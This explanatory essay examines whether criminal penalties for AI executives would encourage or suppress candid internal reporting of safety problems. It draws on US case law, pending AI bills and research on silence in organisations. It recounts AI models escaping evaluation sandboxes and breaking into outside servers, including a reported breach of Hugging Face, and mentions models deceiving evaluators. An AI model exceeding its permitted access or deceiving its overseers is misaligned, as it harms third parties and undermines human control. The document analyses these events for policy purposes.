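# Personal criminal exposure and candid internal reporting at AI developers

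## How bad news reaches the top of a company, and the criminal law that bears on it

Upward reporting means telling people with the power to act about danger or wrongdoing. At a company that develops advanced AI, this mostly means engineers and researchers telling executives. Personal criminal exposure is the chance that an individual will be charged and imprisoned where otherwise only the company would be penalized. Legislators have begun to propose criminal penalties for AI developers. The Frontier Act, a House bill of July 2026, would allow some, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). There are serious arguments both that such penalties would make staff more candid with their superiors and that they would make staff less candid.

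### One finding, passed from hand to hand

Suppose a safety researcher at an AI developer reads the logs of a weekend test. The model was supposed to work inside a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet, but the logs show that it got online and sent requests to another company's server. Nothing visibly broke. She can patch the hole and rerun the test, mention the incident to her manager in passing, or send a written report up the management chain.

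OpenAI has said that models in its cybersecurity evaluations gained internet access and reached other organisations' systems. In July 2026 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team had noticed models getting out to the open internet in late May, weeks before the breach, and an alert on 27 June did not stop the evaluation.

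The researcher in the example has the most accurate knowledge and the least power. If she reports, someone may fix the hole properly, and if the model later does harm, there is a dated record that she raised the problem. But she also slows her own team before a release, may become known as an alarmist, and may suffer retaliation (dismissal, demotion or other harm because of the report). If she configured the sandbox herself, her report of the escape is also a written account of her own mistake.

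The manager who receives her report has a launch date to meet. He would lose time and goodwill by passing it on, over what may turn out to be a misconfigured firewall, but if he withholds it, he becomes the person who knew and didn't report it. It is more comfortable to shorten "model left the sandbox and contacted a third party" to "containment anomaly, patched", which he could defend word for word.

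The next reader may be a company lawyer, who represents the company and not the researcher. An early warning lets her advise the company before anyone gets hurt, which is the best outcome for her client. But the warning could also be used as evidence in court, so she may ask the researcher to stop emailing about the subject and speak only to the legal department. Even if that is sound legal advice, it can reduce the number of people who learn of the danger.

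An executive who hears about the escape can stop the test. She also now has notice, meaning provable receipt of a warning, which a prosecutor can later offer as evidence that she knew. The record helps her if she acts, but it may be the most damaging document in the company if she decides the risk is tolerable and turns out to be wrong. Executives may also ignore a warning they receive. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives about weak monitoring of models under test, months before the breach, and were ignored.

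The board of directors can dismiss the executive, but it mostly hears what she chooses to tell it. Telling the board bad news spreads the responsibility but also gives the board a chance to overrule her.

Four people decide whether to pass the finding on before it reaches the board. If each passes on nine in ten such findings intact, about 66 per cent reach the board. If each becomes slightly more cautious and passes on eight in ten, about 41 per cent do. These numbers are invented, and in a real company the four decisions would influence one another, but the example shows why a legal change that only slightly shifts each person's willingness to pass findings on could considerably change how many reach the board.

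### What a prosecutor must prove about the executive's mind

Most serious crimes have a mental element, which US law divides into grades. In the example of the escaping model, the executive acts with *intent* if she wants the model to break into the other company. She acts with *knowledge* if she is aware that it is doing so, or practically certain that it will. She is *reckless* if she knows of a substantial and unjustified risk that it will and carries on. She is *negligent* if she does not know of such a risk but should.

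The importance of the researcher's memo in a case against an executive depends on the mental state the crime requires. If the crime requires knowledge, the memo may be most of the prosecution's evidence. If recklessness is enough, prosecutors need the memo only to show that she was aware of the risk, so even a tentative "this could happen again" will suffice. For negligence, a court compares her with a careful person in her position, who might have asked about the risk. A related standard, "reason to know", covers someone who had facts from which she should have inferred the danger. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy use that phrase in a bill on AI agents that hack.

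An executive who thought only of her own legal position would have a motive to stay ignorant where the law requires knowledge or recklessness, and a much weaker motive where negligence is enough. A "reason to know" standard falls somewhere between, since she is still better off if the facts never reached her.

### Deliberate ignorance

The crudest form of this tactic is wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true. US courts treat it as knowledge. As early as 1899, the US Supreme Court said that a bank officer who "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of whether a customer has funds can be guilty of wilfully certifying a bad cheque.

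The modern test comes from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a company, Pentalpha, that had copied all but the cosmetic features of a French rival's deep fryer. Pentalpha had bought an overseas model to copy, and its chief executive, John Sham, knew that products made for foreign markets usually carry no US patent markings. He then asked a lawyer for an opinion that the fryer was free to sell, without telling the lawyer that it was a copy. The Court could see no motive for the omission except to manufacture "plausible deniability".

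The Court's test requires that the defendant personally thought the fact highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid finding out. The Court meant this to be harder to prove than recklessness. It rejected the lower court's version, under which deliberate indifference to a known risk was enough, because that version required no active effort to avoid the truth. Savage and McCrary (2012), in *The 'New' Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech*, thought the test placed some much-needed limits on prosecutors. Although the fryer dispute was a civil patent case, the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the test could govern every federal crime that requires knowledge.

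In the case of the Monday memo, an executive who has heard rumours of the escape and tells her staff "don't put that in writing, and don't tell me" fits both halves of the test fairly well. One who never asks, at a company where managers don't pass such findings up, probably fits neither. An executive who makes a general rule that incident reports stay at team level, before she suspects anything in particular, probably falls outside the test too, because she acted deliberately but without the belief it requires. Some of the appeal court decisions that the Court cited were looser; one treated ignorance as deliberate when facts had put the defendant on notice and she intentionally failed to investigate. How much of that looser standard survives the Court's insistence on active avoidance is open to argument. Either way, the doctrine applies more readily to an executive who blocks a specific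 piece of bad news than to one who runs a company where bad news doesn't reach the top.

Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, and his objection has some force here. He wrote that someone can think a fact highly probable but still conclude that it is false, and so not know it. He also doubted that wilfully blind people are always as guilty as those who know, since their guilt may depend on why they stayed blind. An executive who stays away from incident reports so that engineers will speak freely among themselves has a better reason than Sham had, though the two cases can look alike from outside.

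### Conviction without knowledge

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which courts apply only to certain public-welfare laws, a manager who had the power to prevent a violation can be convicted without proof that he knew of it. The standard authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Park* (1975), which also concerns how a warning letter affects its recipient.

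John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found similar conditions in Baltimore. In March 1972, after a second letter, they found improvement but still some contaminated food. Prosecutors charged Acme and Park together. The company pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial and said he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the court fined him $50 on each, under a statute that allowed up to a year in prison.

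The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. The majority said the government makes out its case by showing that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. A defendant may answer that he was "powerless" to do either. Three dissenting justices thought the majority had described a negligence standard but approved jury instructions that did not contain it, and that these instructions in effect told the jury to find Park guilty if it found him guilty.

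Under this doctrine ignorance keeps some practical value for an executive, though far less than under a law that requires knowledge. Because not knowing is no defence, she has every reason to want the memo early, while she can still do something about it. But knowledge can also hurt her at trial, as the FDA's first letter hurt Park. The Court allowed the jury to hear about the letter because it undercut his claim that he had justifiably relied on his staff, since after Philadelphia he was on notice that his system of delegation did not work. Jurors, the majority observed, "may demand more than corporate bylaws to find culpability". A president who had received no such letter would have been equally liable in law but a more sympathetic defendant.

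### Why the company is easier to convict

Acme's guilty plea alongside Park's trial is a familiar pattern. Under US federal law, a company is generally liable for crimes that its employees, however junior, commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. Savage and McCrary list the "collective knowledge" doctrine among the theories prosecutors use to avoid proving that any one person knew. Under this doctrine, the prosecutor adds together what different employees knew. Suppose the researcher knows that the model reached an outside server, a network engineer knows whose server it was, and the manager knows that the test is still running. None of them knows that the company is letting its model intrude on a named business, but the company is treated as knowing it. Not all courts have accepted the doctrine, and they have been warier of combining what different employees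 knew or intended to establish an intent to defraud.

What the researcher knows may already count against the company, even if her memo is never passed up to senior managers. Blocking the memo therefore gives the company little legal benefit and deprives it of the chance to fix the problem. It protects only the individuals who would otherwise have received the memo. Their interests therefore conflict with the company's, and the conflict grows with how much they personally stand to lose.

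### What the company's lawyers can keep confidential

Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. The leading case on how it applies to companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Accountants had found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, was paying foreign officials to win business. The company's general counsel sent a questionnaire to its managers abroad, and he and outside lawyers interviewed 86 employees. The tax authorities demanded the answers, and Upjohn refused. A lower court had limited the privilege to senior people who could act on legal advice, but the Supreme Court sided with Upjohn. It reasoned that middle-level and even lower-level employees can get a company into serious legal trouble and often have the facts its lawyers need.

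The *Upjohn* ruling protects communications with counsel but not the underlying facts. Investigators cannot read what the researcher told counsel, but they may ask her whether the model got out, and she cannot refuse on the ground that she has already told a lawyer. Litigants still confuse the two. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff who cited the "facts" language to try to get the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her complaint. The setting also matters. Upjohn's employees knew they were answering the company's lawyers, at their superiors' direction, so that the company could get legal advice. An ordinary engineering memo from researcher to manager has none of those features, and copying in a lawyer does not by itself add them.

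The privilege belongs to the company, so its managers can normally hand over the interview notes if they later decide that this would help the company. The researcher who spoke in confidence cannot veto that decision. Companies commonly warn employees of this before an interview.

In *Upjohn*, the lower court feared that a broad attorney-client privilege would encourage senior managers to ignore unpleasant facts and would create a "zone of silence" over corporate affairs. The government argued that companies need no privilege, because the risk of civil or criminal liability is reason enough to consult lawyers. The Supreme Court answered that even if companies still investigated their own conduct without the privilege, the depth and quality of those investigations would suffer. Neither the government nor the Court offered any measurements to support its claim.

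### Reports inside and reports to government

An internal report can reach someone able to halt the test the same afternoon, and it leaves the company to decide what to do next, including whether to do anything. A report to a government agency goes to people who can demand documents and bring charges but who may take months to understand the problem. It also takes the matter out of the executive's hands. For example, Upjohn reported itself to the securities regulator and sent a copy of the disclosure to the tax authorities, who immediately opened an investigation. An internal warning carries more weight when the executive believes its author might go outside the company next. Laws against retaliation do not always protect internal and external reporters equally.

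### The question, stated exactly

The outcome of interest is how much accurate bad news reaches someone who can act on it. This is separate from whether the threat of prison deters executives in general, and the two could move in opposite directions, because a frightened executive might take fewer of the risks she knows about but also hear about fewer risks. Accuracy matters because if every engineer began filing memos to protect himself, the number of warnings would rise, and the one about the sandbox might be harder to find.

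There are three main positions on how personal criminal exposure affects internal reporting. The first is that it suppresses bad news, because executives would rather not be told and their subordinates learn not to tell them, or at least not in writing. The opposing position is that it gives dissenting staff leverage, because an executive who has provably received a warning cannot safely ignore it. The third is that the effect depends on who carries the legal risk: staff report bad news if the person with power to stop the danger is liable whether or not anyone told her, and hold it back if liability begins with being told or if the person reporting is also at legal risk.

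## What executives of AI developers could be jailed for

The two American state laws written for the most powerful AI models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, impose financial penalties on companies and carry no prison sentences. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. A developer that breaks SB 53 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

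A state can sue an executive by name. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, describes a civil suit in which Florida's attorney general sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked for an injunction. If the court granted the injunction, Altman would risk jail only by disobeying it.

Section 387 of California's Penal Code punishes managers who conceal certain dangers they know about. The rest of an executive's criminal exposure in December 2026 comes mainly from federal crimes that Congress wrote without AI in mind.

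### Crimes that already apply

Lying to the US government about something material to its work carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false and knew that making it was unlawful. AI developers now have more occasions to make such statements. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 creating a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release. The crime covers voluntary answers too. Suppose an official asks whether a model has ever got out of its sandbox, and an executive replies that containment has always held. She has probably committed a crime if she had read a researcher's memo reporting an escape, but has made an honest mistake if the memo never reached her. Even after reading it, she could have stayed within the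 law by telling the truth or, since the process is voluntary, declining to answer.

Fraud works in much the same way, except that the executive deceives investors rather than officials, and the maximum sentence is 20 years. Prosecutors generally have to show that the executive intended to deceive investors about something that mattered to their decision, although some courts accept recklessness in securities cases. Executives of private companies can also commit fraud. Theranos, a blood-testing firm, was privately held when its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, took investors' money, and a federal jury convicted her in January 2022 of defrauding them. The firm's former laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff, testified that he had warned her before the launch that the tests were not ready. A safety researcher could give similar evidence about a chief executive who told investors that the company's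 models were securely contained.

The main federal offence on records, which also carries up to 20 years, is knowingly destroying, altering or falsifying a record in order to impede a federal investigation or other official business, even if the investigation has not started. An executive would commit it if she read the memo and ordered the test logs deleted because she expected the FBI to ask for them. Teaching staff never to write such memos is not covered, because there is no record to destroy. The offence therefore protects warnings once they exist but, if anything, gives a nervous executive one more reason to prefer a phone call. A neighbouring provision carries up to 10 years for retaliating against someone who gave law enforcement officers truthful information about a federal offence, but it does not protect a researcher who has only written to her manager.

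The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, fits the Hugging Face breach badly because it is aimed at people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Even its offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional unauthorised access. Congress raised the standard for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986, and the Senate committee behind the change said it did not want to punish careless or mistaken access. Dickinson Wright points out that intent is hard to attribute to a company that did not know its agent was breaking in. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, also doubts that existing law gives a clear answer.

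Internal warnings would help a prosecutor, but intent would still be hard to prove. If an executive had learned of the escapes that an OpenAI team noticed in May and kept the tests running, a prosecutor could argue that she was reckless, because she knew the models might break into someone's server, but would struggle to argue that she meant them to. Some legal experts in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) expected any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden, partly because there was no evidence that anyone had designed the models to hack. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau needed to pursue people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that participants at a Washington panel in October warned against presuming that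 a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. Under current law, an executive who ignored the memo probably faces more criminal risk from what she said afterwards than from the break-in.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill on 1 October 2026 that would make such break-ins much easier to prosecute. According to MeriTalk, the AI Agent Accountability Act has separate rules for operators, who run agents, and developers, who build them. The hacking law would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also seek court orders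 to stop either group from committing hacking offences.

The operator's rule requires knowledge that one is running the agent, rather than intent to break in, and hardly any operator could deny knowing that. The dispute would then be about recklessness. Courts look for recklessness in people and companies, not software, so they would presumably look for it in whoever ran the agent. Hawley has described the rule this way too. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an op-ed in which he wrote that users would be liable when they deploy agents recklessly. A memo reporting that the model got out at the weekend would be close to perfect proof that whoever read it and restarted the test on Monday knew the risk. That person may not be an executive. A developer testing its own model could well count as its operator too, and the individual who knowingly ran the agent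 could be the researcher who wrote the memo.

Not having read the memo would do little to help a developer's executives. By late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed cases of models getting out of their tests, so the head of a leading AI company would probably struggle to claim to have had no reason to know that agents can hack. The dispute at trial would more likely be over whether the safeguards were reasonable. Prosecutors could use an ignored memo to show that the company left a known hole open, but if the company had fixed the hole, the memo and the record of the repair would be some of its best evidence.

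Hawley's op-ed described a narrower offence, which would let prosecutors charge companies that *know* their agents can commit crimes and fail to create safeguards. If Congress dropped "reason to know" from the bill, executives would regain much of the benefit of not being told about these capabilities.

The sponsors also described the threat differently. Hawley wrote about making corporations liable, while Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". A company cannot go to prison, so Murphy's threat depends on charging executives individually. Under ordinary principles, prosecutors would then have to prove what the executive herself knew or had reason to know, and could not simply add together what her employees knew.

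### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a much broader bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban building or deploying AI that outperforms humans cognitively in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the SB 53 threshold. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

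*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, says "persons" who attempt to violate or circumvent the bill would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". It compares these penalties to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* gives a narrower account, in which the prison terms apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals unaffiliated with a company, who recklessly violate the law. On that account, a rank-and-file engineer could report what she had built without confessing to a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison, but the word "persons" in the summary could cover her.

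A warning would matter least under the pause. Executives approve and pay for training runs of that size and know roughly how much computation they take, so prosecutors could prove the case without any memo. The ban on superintelligence, however, depends on what a system can do, and the people who test the system find that out first. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) include a capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. An executive who read that a model had deceived its evaluators would learn that she might have violated the ban, and under a recklessness standard she would risk criminal liability from about that moment if she carried on. The bill would therefore give her some incentive to avoid such reports, even though it looks like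 a flat ban. It would also create new occasions for false statements, because companies would have to submit plans to the department before they began development.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Hawley, Murphy and Sanders hold their seats until 2031, so they can reintroduce theirs. But Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, whichever party holds the majority. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, described the Sanders-Casar bill as unlikely to pass. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that the Senate hearing at which Hawley promoted his own plans closed without agreement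 on next steps.

Criminal penalties may not in themselves keep a bill from advancing. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved another Hawley bill, the GUARD Act. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2026) describes criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. That bill addresses a narrow harm to children, and its penalties fall on companies. The AI Agent Accountability Act also addresses a single kind of harm and has a sponsor from each party, so it seems more likely to advance than a ban on a whole line of research.

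Advocates of jail argue that executives will have a strong incentive to make their products safe if they are held personally responsible for the damage those products do. Opponents reply that guilt belongs to whoever commits the crime, and that heavy liability now would hold back American developers in a race with China. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares the Hawley-Murphy proposal to making car manufacturers pay for robberies in which their cars were used for the getaway. The comparison fits cases where a criminal misuses a finished product better than it fits the Hugging Face breach, which no outside criminal directed.

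Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems. People in jobs like his write internal warnings, and the prospect of prison for their superiors evidently did not deter these employees from endorsing the bill. But a few endorsers are a poor guide to what their colleagues would do.

### What a warning does under each offence

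The table applies each of these offences to the same case. A researcher writes a memo about dangerous behaviour in a test, and the executive either never receives it or receives it and carries on regardless.

| Offence | She never receives the memo | She receives it and carries on |
|---|---|---|
| False statement or fraud | An honest mistake if she says all is well | A likely crime if she says all is well |
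| Destroying records | Nothing for her to destroy | A crime only if she gets rid of the evidence to impede an inquiry |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Almost certainly no crime | Probably still no crime, unless she wanted the break-in |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, developer's offence | Exposed if other facts should have alerted her and safeguards were poor | Exposed, with much stronger evidence against her |
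| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, pause | Exposed, because she knows the size of the training run | No real change |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, ban on superintelligence | Probably safe, unless she knew of the risk some other way | Exposed if the memo concerns a banned capability |

The difference between the two columns is roughly the legal benefit an executive gains from not being told. It is large for false statements, fraud and the ban on superintelligence, and close to zero for the pause. But an executive who reads the memo, stops the test and tells the truth about it faces little risk from most of these offences, and under the developer's offence her response would be part of her defence. Ignorance is therefore legally attractive mainly to an executive who expects to carry on whatever the memo contains.

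### What a stock-market listing would add

Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was considering filing for a stock market listing as early as the second half of 2026, and the *Financial Times* reported that December that Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare for one. Preparing to list triggers few of the relevant legal duties and protections. Those in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, generally begin when a company's registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) takes effect.

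From then on the chief executive and the finance chief must certify the company's periodic reports. They can be jailed for up to 10 years for a certificate they know to be false, or up to 20 if they sign it wilfully. The certificates cover the company's finances and disclosures, not the safety of its models, but an internal warning can make a disclosure misleading. In 2018 Google staff wrote a memo for senior executives about a software bug that had exposed users' data. Google's parent company, Alphabet, later told investors in its quarterly reports that the risks to its business had not materially changed, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over those reports. That case was civil, but an AI developer would invite the same accusation if it told investors that its models *might* escape when its executives had a memo showing that one already had, and its chief executive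 would have certified the report.

Staff would also gain protection, because Sarbanes-Oxley forbids a listed company to retaliate against an employee who tells a supervisor or the government about what she reasonably believes to be fraud or a breach of SEC rules. The act does not protect reports of danger alone, whereas SB 53's employee protections are built around catastrophic risk. A researcher who reports a model's escape from its sandbox would be protected under Sarbanes-Oxley only if she reasonably believed that the company was misleading investors about it or committing another violation the act covers. She would therefore have a reason to write up her safety finding as a disclosure problem, which would put the executive who signs the certificate at the greatest legal risk.

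## The case that the threat of jail suppresses bad news

People who hold this view argue that news of danger usually starts with someone who could be blamed for it, so the threat of prison frightens the people whose candour others depend on. Hospital safety specialists have made the argument most fully, because prosecutors have charged their colleagues. In *Statement in Response to the Conviction of Nurse RaDonda Vaught*, Begley (2022), chief nursing officer of the American Hospital Association, repeated the conclusion of the Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human* that "we cannot punish our way to safer medical practices". She objected to prosecuting unintentional acts because it discourages staff from reporting mistakes that a hospital could otherwise prevent from recurring.

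The threat of jail could suppress bad news at an AI developer in four ways. A researcher may fear incriminating herself or getting her colleagues into trouble. Her manager may signal that he would rather not be told. The company's lawyers may take over the reporting channel and restrict its use.

### A nurse convicted with her own words

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, went to get the sedative Versed for a 75-year-old patient, Charlene Murphey. The automated drug cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, so her search for "VE" failed. She used an override, searched for "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those that control breathing. Murphey died. Vaught told the treatment team at once, and later explained what she had done and thought to her employer, investigators and the state nursing board.

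The hospital fired Vaught eight days after the error. Tennessee's health department wrote to her in October 2018 that it would take no disciplinary action, according to Human Factors 101's *Is human error a crime?* (2022). About a week later, an anonymous complaint brought federal inspectors to the hospital, and their findings drew public attention to the death. Prosecutors charged Vaught, but not the hospital, with reckless homicide. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of that charge but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. A judge later sentenced her to three years' probation.

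In *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022), the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which collects reports of drug errors, objected above all that prosecutors repeatedly put Vaught's honest admissions of every misstep before the jury. ISMP thought the hospital's systems deserved much of the blame. The cabinet released a paralysing drug to anyone who typed two letters, the radiology unit had no barcode scanners, and nurses had used the override to fetch almost two dozen drugs for Murphey in the preceding days. A hospital needs a frank account from the nurse to find such faults, but a prosecutor can use that account as a list of what the nurse did wrong. Janie Harvey Garner, who founded a nurses' advocacy group, told reporters, "Now when we tell the truth, we're incriminating ourselves," according to the health-care research firm Advisory Board (2022).

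The researcher who configured her own sandbox has the same problem. For other engineers to learn from the escape, her memo has to explain that she left an outbound connection open, that she skipped the check that would have caught it, and why. The more of this she explains, the more she helps a prosecutor. The constitutional right against self-incrimination would not help her much, since it protects people whom the government compels to testify, and she chose to write to her manager. It would be much safer for her to write only "Containment anomaly, patched." An executive who must explain the escape to the board faces the same choice, and has more to lose if the law targets executives.

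Even a law meant to jail only reckless people may discourage others from reporting their mistakes. Hospitals and airlines that adopt a "just culture" promise not to punish honest mistakes while still punishing recklessness. In *Just Culture* (2007), Sidney Dekker, a safety scholar and former airline pilot, argues that no fixed line separates the two, and that what matters is who gets to draw it. That person usually draws it afterwards, when everyone knows how badly things turned out. ISMP likewise maintains that prosecutors would have brought no charges if Murphey had lived. A researcher writing on Monday morning doesn't know what damage may yet come to light on the other company's server, so she can't tell how her mistake will look later and may keep quiet.

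Vaught might have been found out even if she had said nothing, however, because the cabinet's electronic records would probably have shown which drug she took. AI developers also keep detailed logs, which could reveal an escape that an engineer had concealed. But the logs are enormous, and people have little reason to search them if the escape broke nothing.

### Sparing colleagues and sparing the boss

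Suppose instead that a network engineer two desks away set up the sandbox. Today the researcher's report might lead to an awkward meeting for him. If it could lead to a criminal investigation, she may well tell him about the problem privately and let him fix it. Nobody else who uses the same configuration would then hear about it.

Many people stay silent about colleagues even without the threat of jail. AONL, an association of nursing leaders, describes a survey of more than 3,500 clinicians and health-care administrators in *Cultures of silence among health professionals threaten patient safety, study finds*. The survey found that 32 per cent speak up when they see colleagues doing something potentially harmful, compared with 10 per cent in 2005. Severe penalties could also turn colleagues against one another. For *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, Dekeseredy,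 Haggerty and colleagues (2024) interviewed nurses after the Vaught verdict, some of whom expected frightened staff to shift the blame for errors elsewhere. Accusations would then reach managers quite freely, though they might not be accurate.

Psychologists call the general reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, for "keeping mum about undesirable messages". Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser demonstrated it in 1970. Their participants learned that another person, Glen, had either good or bad news waiting for him, and the experimenters watched what they told him. Participants were less willing to convey the bad news. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to rule out obvious rewards and punishments for the messenger and any past dealings between the two people. According to Vaswani (2014), a student's summary of the experiment, all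 but one participant passed on the message once Glen prompted them.

Later researchers have disagreed about why people hold back bad news. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, messengers seemed to hold back mainly because they privately feared distressing the recipient, and they were no more forthcoming by text or e-mail than face to face. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), which put 330 women into pairs, favoured the explanation that messengers worry about how they themselves will look. If people hold back to spare the recipient, a law that turns a warning into evidence against the boss makes the news more distressing and should make them more reluctant to deliver it. If they are worried about their own image, the boss's legal exposure should matter less. Either way, Glen got his message by asking for it, and an executive who asks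 her staff directly whether any model has got out will probably hear more than one who waits to be told.

Executives and managers can also discourage people from bringing them bad news. A manager at an AI developer can deter memos about failed containment tests without forbidding them, by asking in front of the team whether the researcher is *certain* the model left the sandbox, or by praising people who "don't escalate noise". Morrison and Milliken argued in *Organizational silence* (2000) that this kind of silence is collective and spreads as employees work out together what is safe to say. Their paper set out a theoretical model rather than new measurements. In a later summary, NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, they cited a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

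Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin followed this up in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), interviewing 40 employees from a range of industries about what they had kept from their bosses. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* reports that silence was very common among them. Their reasons included fear of retaliation, of damaging a relationship and of harming other people. None of these studies varied the boss's legal position, so applying them to criminal exposure requires assuming that a boss who fears prison will be less welcoming to bad news than one who fears only for her budget.

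The best-known evidence that a boss's attitude affects whether staff report mistakes comes from Amy Edmondson's study of drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected well-led units to have fewer errors, but Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* recounts that units whose members rated their nurse manager more highly had higher rates of detected errors. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the rates in the best and worst units differed more than tenfold. Edmondson then had a second researcher, who did not know her results, observe and interview the staff. He found that some units treated mistakes as normal and worth documenting. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that in others, a nurse who erred felt like a naughty two-year-old. Across the units, openness correlated closely with higher rates of detected errors.

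Edmondson concluded that the detected rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. Suppose one AI developer's models escape 20 times in a year and its staff report 15 of the escapes, while another developer's models escape 40 times and its staff report four. The second developer would look almost four times as safe despite having twice as many escapes. If reports fell after Congress passed a criminal law, the count alone would not show whether developers had become more careful or staff had become less willing to report. Edmondson's sample of eight units was very small, and she did not assign managers to units at random, but her distinction between making errors and reporting them applies to most of the other evidence too.

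### When lawyers take over the channel

A company lawyer who tells the researcher to stop e-mailing about the escape may also appoint three people to investigate under her direction and ask them to report orally. This helps keep the matter privileged, but a team testing another model in an identical sandbox may never learn that its sandbox has the same hole. The researcher knows that the model found a password in a shared file, and that the file is on every test machine. The executive may hear only that "counsel is reviewing a configuration issue". General Motors even gave its staff a list of words to avoid.

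An executive who fears prison may hire her own lawyer, who owes nothing to the company and may tell her to write nothing, ask for nothing in writing and say little even to colleagues. The company's counsel, by contrast, has a reason to want a security flaw fixed, because the company will pay for the next break-in. Vaught's case shows why a lawyer would advise a client to say little. ISMP says it did not occur to her to protect herself until prosecutors charged her, and the jury watched a two-hour video of state investigators questioning her. The argument for this mechanism rests on incentives and individual cases like hers. It is harder to test than the others because lawyers' advice is confidential.

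### Companies that would rather not look

Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, made an economic version of the argument in a 1994 article, *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. She considered companies that are liable for their employees' crimes no matter how hard they try to prevent them. Closer monitoring by such a company deters some crimes, but it also produces evidence of those that still occur, which makes the authorities more likely to punish the company. If the second effect outweighs the first, the company can reduce its expected penalties by monitoring less.

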